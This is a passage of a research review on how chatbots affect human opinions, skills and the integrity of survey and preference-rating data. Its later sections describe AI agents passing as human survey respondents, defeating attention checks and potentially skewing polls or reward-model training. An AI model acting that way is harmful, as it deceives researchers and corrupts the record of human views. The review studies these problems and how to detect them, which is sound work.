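Rani and colleagues ran a longer study in which a chatbot again tried to persuade people, this time towards the correct answer. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed the same items with the chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot's prompt was adapted from the conspiracy experiment. Of 105 people recruited, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

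While people were using the chatbot, their accuracy on the items they discussed rose by about 21 percentage points on average, and people who had started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations.

Participants didn't get better at judging news without help. Their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, though this difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot fell clearly, by 15.3 points over the month. Accuracy on real news hardly changed, but participants increasingly took fake items for real.

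The researchers suspect that people had come to depend on the chatbot. Tiredness is another possibility, because the unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session, and people may have put less effort into it by the third visit. The study had no comparison group doing the same task without AI, so its results can't separate these explanations. Dependence and tiredness would both fit the milder result at the start of each session, when people were fresh and hadn't used the chatbot for two weeks.

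The study measured skill rather than opinions or values, but it bears on how far a chatbot's influence spreads. Two months after the conspiracy experiment, people still doubted the theory they had discussed. In this study, which used a similar prompt, conversations about particular headlines gave people no lasting help with later ones. Participants also did noticeably worse just after using the chatbot than expected from their results at the start of the session, so a researcher who wants unaided answers should ask for them before any AI-assisted task.

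## Opinions and values in whole populations over time

The chatbot experiments followed people for ten months at most, and most participants had only one or a few conversations. Many people now use chatbots every week, so an effect might show up in national surveys or in large collections of online text. To recognise it, researchers need to know how much opinions and values change without AI.

### Lasting change and temporary change

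Suppose a survey asks a man in 2008 whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. He agrees, but in 2010 he disagrees. He may have changed his mind, or he may have misread the question or been in a bad mood. A third answer in 2012 helps to tell these apart. If he changed his mind for good, his 2010 answer should predict his 2012 answer better than his 2008 answer does. If his opinion is settled and his answers vary around it, both earlier answers should predict it equally well.

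Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this test to 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They predicted the third answer, $y_3$, from the first two:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta y_1$$

Here $\beta$ measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and $\phi$ is the share of the weight given to the more recent of the two. A $\phi$ of 0.5 means that opinions are settled, and a $\phi$ near 1 means that changes last. For most items $\phi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 items showed no evidence of lasting change.

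For one question, interviewers asked 2,259 people whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257 (129) would give the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

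The real number is probably about twice that. Suppose $x$ of the 257 people changed for good and repeated their new answer, while the others had an even chance of repeating it. Then $x + (257-x)/2 = 147$, so $x = 37$, or 1.6% of the sample. That is still much smaller than the 11% who changed their answer at least temporarily.

Kiley and Vaisey estimated that lasting change over two years was below 1% for most items and never above 5%. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) warn that neither this method nor their later one can measure exactly what share of people changed, so these percentages are rough. The later method uses all three answers rather than only predicting the last, and its results favour settled opinions more strongly. Of 536 combinations of item and panel, 71% fitted settled opinions best, 16% fitted lasting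 change, and the rest were unclear.

On most questions, a person's survey answer from four years ago predicts their current view about as well as their answer from two years ago, which is encouraging for anyone using archived survey data.

### Rates for a slow and a fast item

These shares give rough ceilings on how far individual change can move the average. For a yes/no question with an even split, the standard deviation is 0.5. If 1% of people permanently change their answer over two years, all in the same direction, the average moves by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.01 standard deviations a year.

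| Item | Lasting change in two years | Most the average could move in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion after rape (slow) | 0.8% by Kiley and Vaisey's count, 1.6% by the calculation above | About 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations |
| The fastest items, such as confidence in the executive branch | Up to 5%, or 10% on the same adjustment | About 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations |

Usually some people move each way and the average moves less. The table also leaves out change that comes from new generations.

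The answers that changed fastest were mostly about things that had themselves changed. Confidence in the executive branch changed most in the panel interviewed before and after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, and answers about banks and finding a job changed around the time of the 2008 recession. People were also more likely to make a lasting change in their party identification than in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative.

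This only partly supports the idea that values outlast opinions. Views on abortion and civil liberties, which are opinions on specific questions, were mostly settled. Views on whether children should obey adults or think for themselves are closer to values, yet they showed some lasting change. Whether a survey item refers to something in the news may be a better guide to how quickly it goes stale than whether it sounds abstract.

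#### Longer panels

Four years may be too short to detect changes that follow marriage, parenthood or retirement. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and points to growing evidence that such transitions change attitudes and values. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* examines 610 items from seven surveys in five countries and concludes that change within a person is common but explains only a small share of the lasting differences between people's answers. Another version of the study adds that Americans with a college degree change less often than those without one.

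### Generational replacement

A population's opinions can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Suppose 2% of adults are replaced this way each year, and the newcomers are 20 percentage points more likely to agree with some statement than the people who died. Agreement then rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, or about 0.008 standard deviations, which is close to the rate for the slow item.

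Small yearly changes in opinion add up over decades. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, but three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If support had fallen to 10% by then, it would have dropped by an average of about one percentage point a year, or about 0.02 standard deviations.

Public opinion on marijuana and gay marriage shifted in the same period. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the change on marijuana mainly to generational replacement, whereas many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage.

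A population's opinions can change through generational replacement or because individuals change their minds, and old data go out of date differently in each case. After generational replacement, a survey from 2010 may still describe its surviving respondents well, and a researcher can bring it closer to the present by giving less weight to older respondents and adding answers from people who have come of age since. Weighting can't correct the answers of respondents who have changed their minds.

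### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues propose that the feedback loop between chatbots and the people they learn from could lead a whole population to false beliefs that are hard to reverse. This would happen because users count the same evidence twice when they take a chatbot's answer as independent support for an opinion that the chatbot learned partly from users like them.

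Their mathematical model has one AI system and $N-1$ people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations of their own and also listens to the AI, which listens to everyone. Let $\lambda_1$ be the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a false belief if

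$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and otherwise reaches the truth. With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. With millions of users, the condition looks almost impossible to avoid.

That impression depends on trust levels staying fixed as the group grows. If the AI instead gives each person a weight of $1/(N-1)$, as in a plain average, the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. They omit outside checks on people's beliefs, such as fact-checking.

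They then simulated the loop in ordinary language, using GPT-4.1 Nano to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people. They had started split into two camps on one of the topics.

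The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement on an extreme view. It provides little evidence of how often this would happen with real people, because the simulated people were told to trust the authority and saw no new evidence over the 200 rounds. A language model told to trust an expert may also defer more easily than a person would.

### Diversity in WildChat

The researchers looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users of a website that offered access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for about a year. They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup", and arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree with related ones on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

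Their measure, lineage diversity, takes two random concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the tree and $|B|$ the number in that branch, then

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \text{average}(|T|/|B|)}{\log |T|}$$

If every pair in a tree of a million concepts shares a branch of 1,000, the ratio is always 1,000 and $D = 1 - 3/6 = 0.5$. $D$ ranges from 0, when all pairs are identical, to 1, when all are unrelated.

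Value-laden diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence is that the trend in diversity turned downwards at each of three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The paper's abstract describes sudden drops, but the statistical test measures a change in slope, so diversity could have started to fall faster without dropping suddenly on those dates.

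For one of the two GPT-3.5 switches, none of the three alternative measures showed a clear fall in value-laden diversity, and one suggested a rise.

#### Other explanations for the falls

New users may have arrived around the time of a switch, or existing users may have moved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared heavy users with themselves over time, controlling for language, date and other factors. All six versions of the analysis linked model updates to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure, based on 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07. These results make a change in the user base a less likely explanation, but they apply only to the most active 1% of users.

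People may also have asked about different things, because a more capable version can attract new kinds of task and news can make many people ask about the same event. Lineage diversity is very sensitive to such changes. If a single concept makes up a tenth of all mentions, one pair of mentions in a hundred is identical, and in a tree of a million concepts $D$ can't exceed 0.33 even if every other pair is unrelated. Two of the three new versions have the same date, 25 January, in their names, so one outside event could have affected both results.

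Pasted text is another possibility. If a user copied a chatbot's essay into a new message and asked for a shorter version, the researchers' software would attribute the essay's concepts to the user, because it assigned concepts according to who sent the message. The researchers removed messages with the same opening as many others, which were probably automated, but that filter wouldn't catch an individual essay. The software also listed concepts that a message only implied. In the researchers' example, somebody asks whether any government has studied "reality shifting", and the list of related concepts includes "conspiracy theory", which the user never mentioned.

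Even a real fall in concept diversity would not show that users' beliefs had become more alike. If 100 people ask about abortion and half of them oppose it, their messages share a concept but their opinions are evenly split. WildChat provides evidence about topics in text, and the researchers call that evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the falls happened.

### Political comments on Reddit

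Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, come closer to measuring opinion. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on Reddit's largest political forum. The data cover three months before and after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress in 2021. For example, Republicans prefer "death tax" to "estate tax".

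They conclude that ChatGPT made liberal-leaning authors more liberal and conservative-leaning authors more conservative. Their estimate is the change around ChatGPT's release minus the change in the same months a year earlier. Readers can separate these two changes using the published coefficients.

| Change in average score | Around 1 December 2021 | Around ChatGPT's release in 2022 | Difference attributed to ChatGPT |
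|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

After ChatGPT's release, neither group moved much, and conservative-leaning authors moved slightly in the liberal direction. Nearly all of the estimated polarisation comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre.

Regression to the mean could explain that earlier movement. Wang and colleagues sorted authors into liberal and conservative groups using comments from June to the start of December 2021. That period includes all the "before" months in the comparison year. Someone who happened to use unusually liberal words that autumn would be put in the liberal group, then look more moderate in December without having changed their opinions. The sorting period ended almost exactly a year before ChatGPT's release, so it could also create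 what looks like a sudden break at the release date.

The researchers repeated the analysis with earlier false release dates and found no polarisation. But regression to the mean wouldn't necessarily produce polarisation at those dates. Sorting authors by their 2020 comments, which fall outside both comparison periods, would be a better check.

Wang and colleagues also report that comments became less toxic, by about the gap between the median comment and the 25th percentile. Sorting by political slant doesn't explain this. But the months before ChatGPT's release included the campaign for the midterm elections of 8 November 2022, and the comparison year had no such election, so comments may have become less toxic because the campaign ended.

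They also found that comments flagged as AI-generated by a detector agreed with the post they answered more often than other comments did. If that holds up, counting comments for and against a policy would misrepresent public opinion, even if no commenter had changed their mind.

### Surveys of people who use AI

National surveys can measure opinions directly, but the large recent ones on AI mostly record who uses it and what people think of it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults now use chatbots, but only 16% think AI will make society better. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) covers use and perceptions in a representative panel of 12,224 Americans, surveyed in two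 waves spanning a year. Adding a few questions on values to panels like these would make them far more useful for studying whether AI changes what people think.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, equal to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote. It also notes that evidence of effects on political beliefs is hard to find.

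*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) randomly assigned people to research political topics with a chatbot or by searching the internet. People learned about as much either way. Replacing search with a chatbot may therefore make little difference to what people know, but the experiment covers a single research session rather than months of use.

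Researchers don't agree on which effect to expect. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots against tens of thousands of survey responses and found that all of them nudged conversations away from extreme positions. He didn't measure people's opinions afterwards. Opinions should move towards the middle if users follow the nudges, but spread apart if chatbots mostly agree with whatever users already think. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month experiment, describes these as competing predictions that nobody has adequately tested over a politically meaningful period.

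### The missing comparison group

People choose whether to use AI, so comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate AI's effect on their views. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) document a persistent partisan gap in AI use at work, with Democrats reporting more use. A survey could therefore find that AI users hold more liberal views even if AI had changed nobody's mind. Following the same people over time helps, but if Democrats and Republicans react differently to an election, the views of users and non-users will still diverge for reasons unrelated to AI.

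Non-users are also exposed to AI's influence. In September 2025, 53% of American adults said they never used language models to learn about politics, according to Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*. Only 15% of voters planned to ask chatbots for political information in 2026, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, but many more were likely to see AI-written summaries in search results. Non-users also talk to people who use chatbots. If AI's influence spreads through those conversations, the gap between users and non-users will be smaller than AI's full effect.

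The podcast study dealt with a similar problem by comparing "delve" with words that ChatGPT rarely affects. The same comparison is harder to make for opinions, because there is no obvious set of opinions that chatbots don't affect.

A population-wide effect could also be too small to distinguish from ordinary change. Suppose half of adults use chatbots, and this permanently moves each user's answer to a survey question by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction. The national average would then move by 0.05 standard deviations. Two surveys of 5,000 people each could barely detect this, since the margin of error on the difference is about 0.04. But the fastest-changing items in Kiley and Vaisey's data could move that far in a year without AI, so the surveys couldn't show what caused the shift.

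Their test wouldn't settle the matter either, because $\phi$ wouldn't rise under the two effects people worry about most, a common shift towards AI's views and homogenisation. If AI pushed everybody's answers the same distance in the same direction, the shift would go into $\alpha$, and if it pulled everybody towards the average, the change would go into $\beta$. Researchers would have to track the average and the spread separately to notice these effects.

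### What better studies would need

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of studying long-term effects. Randomised trials can identify causes, but the chatbot trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks, participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations. Records of everyday use are more natural, but companies hold most of them and outside events complicate the results. Simulations can cover long periods without exposing anyone to harm, but simulated people become less realistic over time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the approaches and pairing conversation records with established questionnaires, including scales of basic values.

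A good trial would measure opinions and values before it began and at least twice afterwards, so that researchers could tell lasting shifts from temporary ones. To detect a lasting effect of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power, it would also need about 6,300 people in each of two groups, or roughly half that if earlier answers predict later ones well. The proposed six-month experiment would recruit 600 to 900 people in total, which is enough to detect a large effect but not one this small.

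Researchers could study AI's effect on opinions by varying a chatbot's replies, since asking thousands of people to give up AI for a year is hardly practical. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters the replies for randomly chosen users. Everyone would keep using AI, and any later difference in opinion between these users and the rest would come from the altered replies. Companies could run the same experiment on a much larger scale.

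Researchers would also need to know what answers people were getting from chatbots at the time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for systems that put the same questions to many models every day or week and keep the answers. Researchers could then check whether opinions moved after a particular model's answers on an issue changed, and whether they moved less on issues where its answers stayed the same.

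Comparing two versions of a chatbot can't show what people would think if they had never used one. The closest available evidence comes from panels that began before November 2022 and still interview the same people. The General Social Survey's panels ended in 2014, so other surveys must provide this evidence, and their latest answers are useful only if people still fill in the questionnaires themselves.

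## Surveys and preference ratings as records of human views

When a survey respondent submits a chatbot's answer, the survey may record an opinion the respondent doesn't hold, even though the chatbot hasn't changed their mind. In the co-writing experiments, by contrast, people answered for themselves after an assistant had influenced them. The ratings that companies use to train chatbots can also misrepresent raters' views if raters submit a chatbot's judgments as their own.

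### Polished answers, copied answers and automated agents

Suppose a survey asks what drone operators should do with footage of people's homes. One woman types "they should delete it, its creepy" and has a chatbot tidy the sentence, which changes some of her wording but not her position. Another respondent pastes the question into a chatbot and submits the reply, although he may have no view on drones or may disagree with it. A third leaves the whole survey to an AI agent, software that can operate a web browser on its own. The agent chooses the ratings and writes the text, so that response contains no human opinion.

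Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, place these cases on a continuum from a little AI help to full delegation, with no clear cutoff. They add that people may answer differently just because they expect AI to be involved in a study. Janet Xu, a Stanford researcher interviewed in Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024), worries less about people who use a chatbot to express a view they already have than about people who borrow its account of what others think.

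Researchers usually can't tell which of these happened, because they see only the finished answer. Occasionally, comparing two answers reveals the copying. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025), two respondents described a personal experience at work. Each account would have looked genuine on its own, but both began "At work, I was tasked with" and concerned a script for large data files.

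### Open answers

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, they found that 34% had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey, about a quarter of participants said they did so sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently.

The 34% is a share of people, and the share of answers that AI helped with is probably much lower. For example, if a quarter of people used AI for one answer in five, and another 9% used it for four in five, AI would have helped with about 12% of all answers. The most common reason people gave was needing help to express their thoughts, which sounds more like polishing their own answers than copying AI's.

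Zhang and her co-authors compared AI-generated text with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT, to see how copying would affect a dataset. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A survey full of copied answers would therefore make people look more tolerant than they are. But the researchers generated the AI text themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence about respondents who only wanted help with a sentence.

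Men, Republicans, Black respondents and people with college degrees were more likely to report using AI. If AI makes answers milder, an apparent difference in attitudes between two groups in a survey could instead reflect how often each group uses a chatbot.

#### The drone survey

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) checked survey answers for signs of AI use. In the summer of 2025, the researchers paid 250 Americans to answer questions about drones and privacy, some on Prolific and others on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. The survey page recorded copying and pasting. The researchers suspected AI use if respondents copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted text as many times as there were open-ended questions, or admitted to using AI.

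By this test, 8% of participants on Prolific (only four of 50) and 84% on MTurk used AI for the basic version of the survey. Everyone on Prolific denied using AI.

Suspected AI users wrote longer answers, with a median of 31 words compared with 12 for other participants. They typically mentioned four themes rather than one, yet their answers were closer to each other in meaning. 11% asked for their data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the others. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, such as Alan Turing. Among the other 153 participants, only one named a scientist, and many chose a friend or a relative.

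The paper's percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on MTurk, while 145 of the other 153 participants were on Prolific. Comparing these groups is therefore almost the same as comparing the two websites, a problem the paper doesn't resolve. AI use is a good explanation for the answers about dinner with Turing, since chatbots give similar answers, but people on MTurk may care less about deleting their data for reasons unrelated to AI.

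Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use. When they asked people on Prolific not to use it, the share suspected of using it fell from 8% to zero, though with 50 people in each group this could be chance. On MTurk they disabled copying and pasting, but preventing AI use doesn't help much if participants don't intend to answer the questions themselves. At least 27.5% still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

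### Fixed-choice items

Someone who uses AI only to improve their English will still choose their own answer to a fixed-choice item, such as a rating from 1 to 5, so this kind of help should affect surveys made up of ratings less than surveys with written answers. But if an AI system chooses the rating, there is no text to check for signs of AI use.

In the drone survey, suspected AI users answered six of the nine fixed-choice questions significantly differently from other respondents. They were more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules on data. Chatbots may have picked these answers, or people may have clicked without reading. Careless clicking looks more likely for many of them, because only 67% of suspected AI users passed a reading-comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, and commercial chatbots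 answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them. So a copied open answer can be a sign that the same person's ratings are unreliable, even if they chose those ratings without AI.

An experiment with AI agents shows more directly how little a rating reveals about its source. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each and compared the results with answers from 3,242 people on Prolific. The survey asked for free associations with "artificial intelligence" and for ratings from 0 to 10 on topics such as trust in AI. Every agent's written answers were far from the human average, but their ratings were not.

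This comparison concerns averages, and agents' ratings can still distort the variance. Suppose people's ratings average 5 and agents that always answer 5 make up a tenth of the sample. The average stays at 5, but the variance falls by a tenth, so people appear to agree more than they do. A researcher studying homogenisation could mistake the lower variance for a change in human opinion.

Including at least one open question in a ratings survey would give researchers text to check for signs of AI use. But AI agents may get better at imitating human text, and researchers can't tell from a suspicious paragraph what the person would have answered.

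### The dispute over automated respondents

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could pass as a survey respondent. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions designed to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human. He also found that a malicious user could use the agent to skew a poll.

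A few fake respondents can change a survey's result if they all favour the same side. If 48% of real respondents support a policy and every fake one does too, the result reaches 50% once fakes make up 3.8% of the sample. The same number of fakes would barely move the result if they answered as real people do. How much the dispute matters therefore depends on the number of agents and what their users want.

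Westwood's experiment couldn't show how many AI agents were already taking surveys, and he acknowledged that no precise measure existed. He cited a finding that 34% of Prolific users had used AI to answer open-ended questions, and one company's estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent. Neither figure measures how common agents are, because the first counts people who got help from AI and the second includes every kind of fraud.

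Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood's agent completing a survey he gave it isn't evidence that agents have contaminated surveys widely. They say an agent would also need an account, a believable history and consistent behaviour across many surveys to go unnoticed in a panel while the platform checked for fraud. Leib Litman, co-founder of the survey platform CloudResearch, makes a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He compares completing a supplied survey to robbing a piggy bank, and operating unnoticed in a panel to robbing a bank vault.

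This argument holds better for large-scale fraud than for individuals who delegate a survey to an agent. A real person with a verified account and a long history could do this, and the account would still look genuine. Although that person couldn't easily create hundreds of respondents, hundreds of people could each delegate their own survey.

Andrew Gordon and David Rothschild, who co-wrote the reply, declare competing interests. Gordon works for Prolific, and Rothschild previously advised it. The journal *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply in May 2026, and they then posted it themselves. They criticise Westwood for withholding his code. Releasing it could help fraudsters, but without it other researchers can't fully check his results.

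### Measured prevalence

Two studies from 2026 tried to count AI agents among survey respondents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues) covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and in no more than 1% on any other platform. The detected responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so they looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of modern AI. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help.

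Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study, employed two of its authors and built the detector. The company has a commercial stake in the result. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, advertises a guarantee that the company will pay customers twice the cost of any response in which it detects an agent. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that five AI systems had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. This is strong evidence that it works on those five systems, but an agent built to avoid detection might evade it. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to join the study, points out that outsiders can't test the detector.

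*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives higher numbers. Its researchers developed tests that separated agents from verified humans, then used them on seven platforms, where between 6% and 41% of participants failed. Among humans tested in person, 2.4% failed. If the tests catch every agent and humans fail equally often online, the share of agents $a$ follows from the share of failures $f$:

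$$a = \frac{f - 0.024}{1 - 0.024}$$

Prolific's 6% failure rate would then mean that about 3.7% of respondents were agents. But people at home are probably more distracted than people in a room with a researcher, so more of them may fail. The true share of agents could be well below 3.7%, and perhaps compatible with the 1% from Gordon's study.

| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
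|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | People who say they have used AI for open answers | – | 34% (Prolific) |
| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted suspicious text or admitted AI use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | Responses that a detector attributed to agents | 11–16% | At most 1% on each |
| *Estimating the threat* | People who failed tests for AI | 40% | 6% (Prolific), 10% (CloudResearch) |

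Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the table lists people who get help from AI separately from AI agents that work alone. On Prolific, AI help with written answers seems to be common enough to matter, but full automation was rare in early 2026. MTurk did badly on every measure the researchers used.

MTurk's problems began before AI. Between 2018 and 2023, Litman's team investigated MTurk respondents who gave poor answers and looked like bots. The team showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that these respondents were people, many with limited English, who took surveys for money. A study that attributed every bad answer to AI would have greatly overestimated AI contamination.

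AI agents may not remain rare in surveys. Some of those in the nine-agent experiment used freely available software and, on a suitable computer, cost only electricity to run. Rilla and colleagues argue that this weakens one of the main reasons for expecting few agents, namely that surveys pay too little to cover the expense. They haven't shown that such fraud would be profitable on a large scale. Current commercial agents also refuse some surveys. In tests by Xu and Malkin in February 2026, one refused all 90 attempts, and another refused all 30 attempts in which the survey asked for human answers only.

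### Probability panels and interviews

Prolific and MTurk are opt-in platforms, where anyone who qualifies can sign up. For a probability panel, researchers invite people chosen at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* explains that a fraudster can't volunteer for such a panel.

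Cheating also pays far less on Pew Research Center's own panel than on opt-in surveys. Pew imagines someone running five automated accounts that each take 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 per survey, which would earn $30,000 a month. Members of its panel have one account, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive an average of $11 for each, so cheating would earn them at most $22 a month. Pew describes panels like its own as "generally immune" to bogus respondents.

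This argument is based on incentives and mainly concerns fraud, and it comes from an organisation that runs such a panel. An honest panel member who struggles to explain her views on immigration can still ask a chatbot for help, whether or not she earns much from the survey. Members of probability panels do seem to be more attentive. Langer Research Associates (2026) quotes a study by Pape and Price that found disengagement to be "far less prevalent" in them than in opt-in panels. That should reduce copying as well, though the study did not examine AI use.

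Face-to-face interviews offer more protection, since a respondent can't easily consult a chatbot during one. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates supervised and identity-checked studies as lower risk, and online tasks with a lot of writing as the highest risk. But interviews cost more, and people may hide unpopular views from an interviewer. A practical compromise would be to interview a random part of an online panel in person and ask the same questions. If the people interviewed gave more varied answers than the rest, AI use among the online respondents would be one possible cause.

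Researchers can compare new answers with old ones on questions that surveys have asked for decades. If answers suddenly became less varied on an opt-in platform but not in a face-to-face survey, that would suggest a problem with the platform's data rather than a change in public opinion.

### Preference ratings

People who rate chatbots typically see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, as OpenAI did with its rankings for ChatGPT. In a common version, the reward model gives answers A and B scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

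$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If raters choose A and B equally often, the scores are equal. If they choose A 60% of the time, A's score is about 0.4 higher than B's.

Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, but some raters ask a chatbot to decide, and the chatbot picks the short answer only 10% of the time. If those raters supply 30% of the choices, the short answer wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% of the time. The reward model would then score the long answer higher, and the next model would learn to write long answers, even though no rater has changed their mind and most people still prefer the short one. In this example, the ranking reverses once chatbots make more than a fifth of the choices.

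#### Raters who use AI

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of AI use among paid online workers. In it, 161 people on Prolific summarised scientific abstracts, and a classifier trained on older human summaries and on AI-written ones estimated that about a third had used AI. An earlier run of the task on MTurk gave estimates of 33% to 46%. In a later experiment with 720 people, asking them not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Gordon and Rothschild were among the co-authors, so their doubts about automated agents don't extend to people who use AI for help.

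Newer figures, such as the 8% and 84% from the drone survey, also come from written answers and can't simply be applied to ratings. Summarising a scientific abstract is hard work that a chatbot does in seconds, whereas choosing between two answers takes one click. But careful rating can also be hard if it means reading two long answers about tax law and checking which is right. A rater who wants to save time can guess or ask a chatbot, and neither leaves pasted text behind. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro expected workers to start using AI for multiple-choice tasks too, for much the same reasons they used it for summaries.

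Developers can include pairs of answers where one has an error that chatbots usually miss but an attentive person would notice. They can also pay raters for the time careful reading takes. Employing known raters in a supervised office would further reduce copying from chatbots, but it would probably also narrow the range of people whose preferences the model learns.

#### Ratings without an AI-free past

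A researcher who doubts recent survey answers about abortion can go back to surveys from 2010. Developers have no such earlier record of preferences between chatbot answers, because every rater has to read at least some AI text before choosing.

Preference ratings are also limited to the answers that models offer. If both answers are long and cautious, a rater can't record a preference for a blunt one. Training on earlier ratings influences the next model's answers, so later raters choose among options that earlier raters helped to select. Even honest ratings would therefore capture only a narrow part of what people want.

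Exposure may also change raters' tastes, but the evidence is indirect. In the five-day experiment on relationship advice, people's ratings of the chatbot's usefulness rose from day to day, but they never had to choose between answers. Familiarity can also lower ratings, since a rater who has learned to recognise chatbot prose, as scientists did with "delve", may mark down an answer that would have impressed them in 2022.

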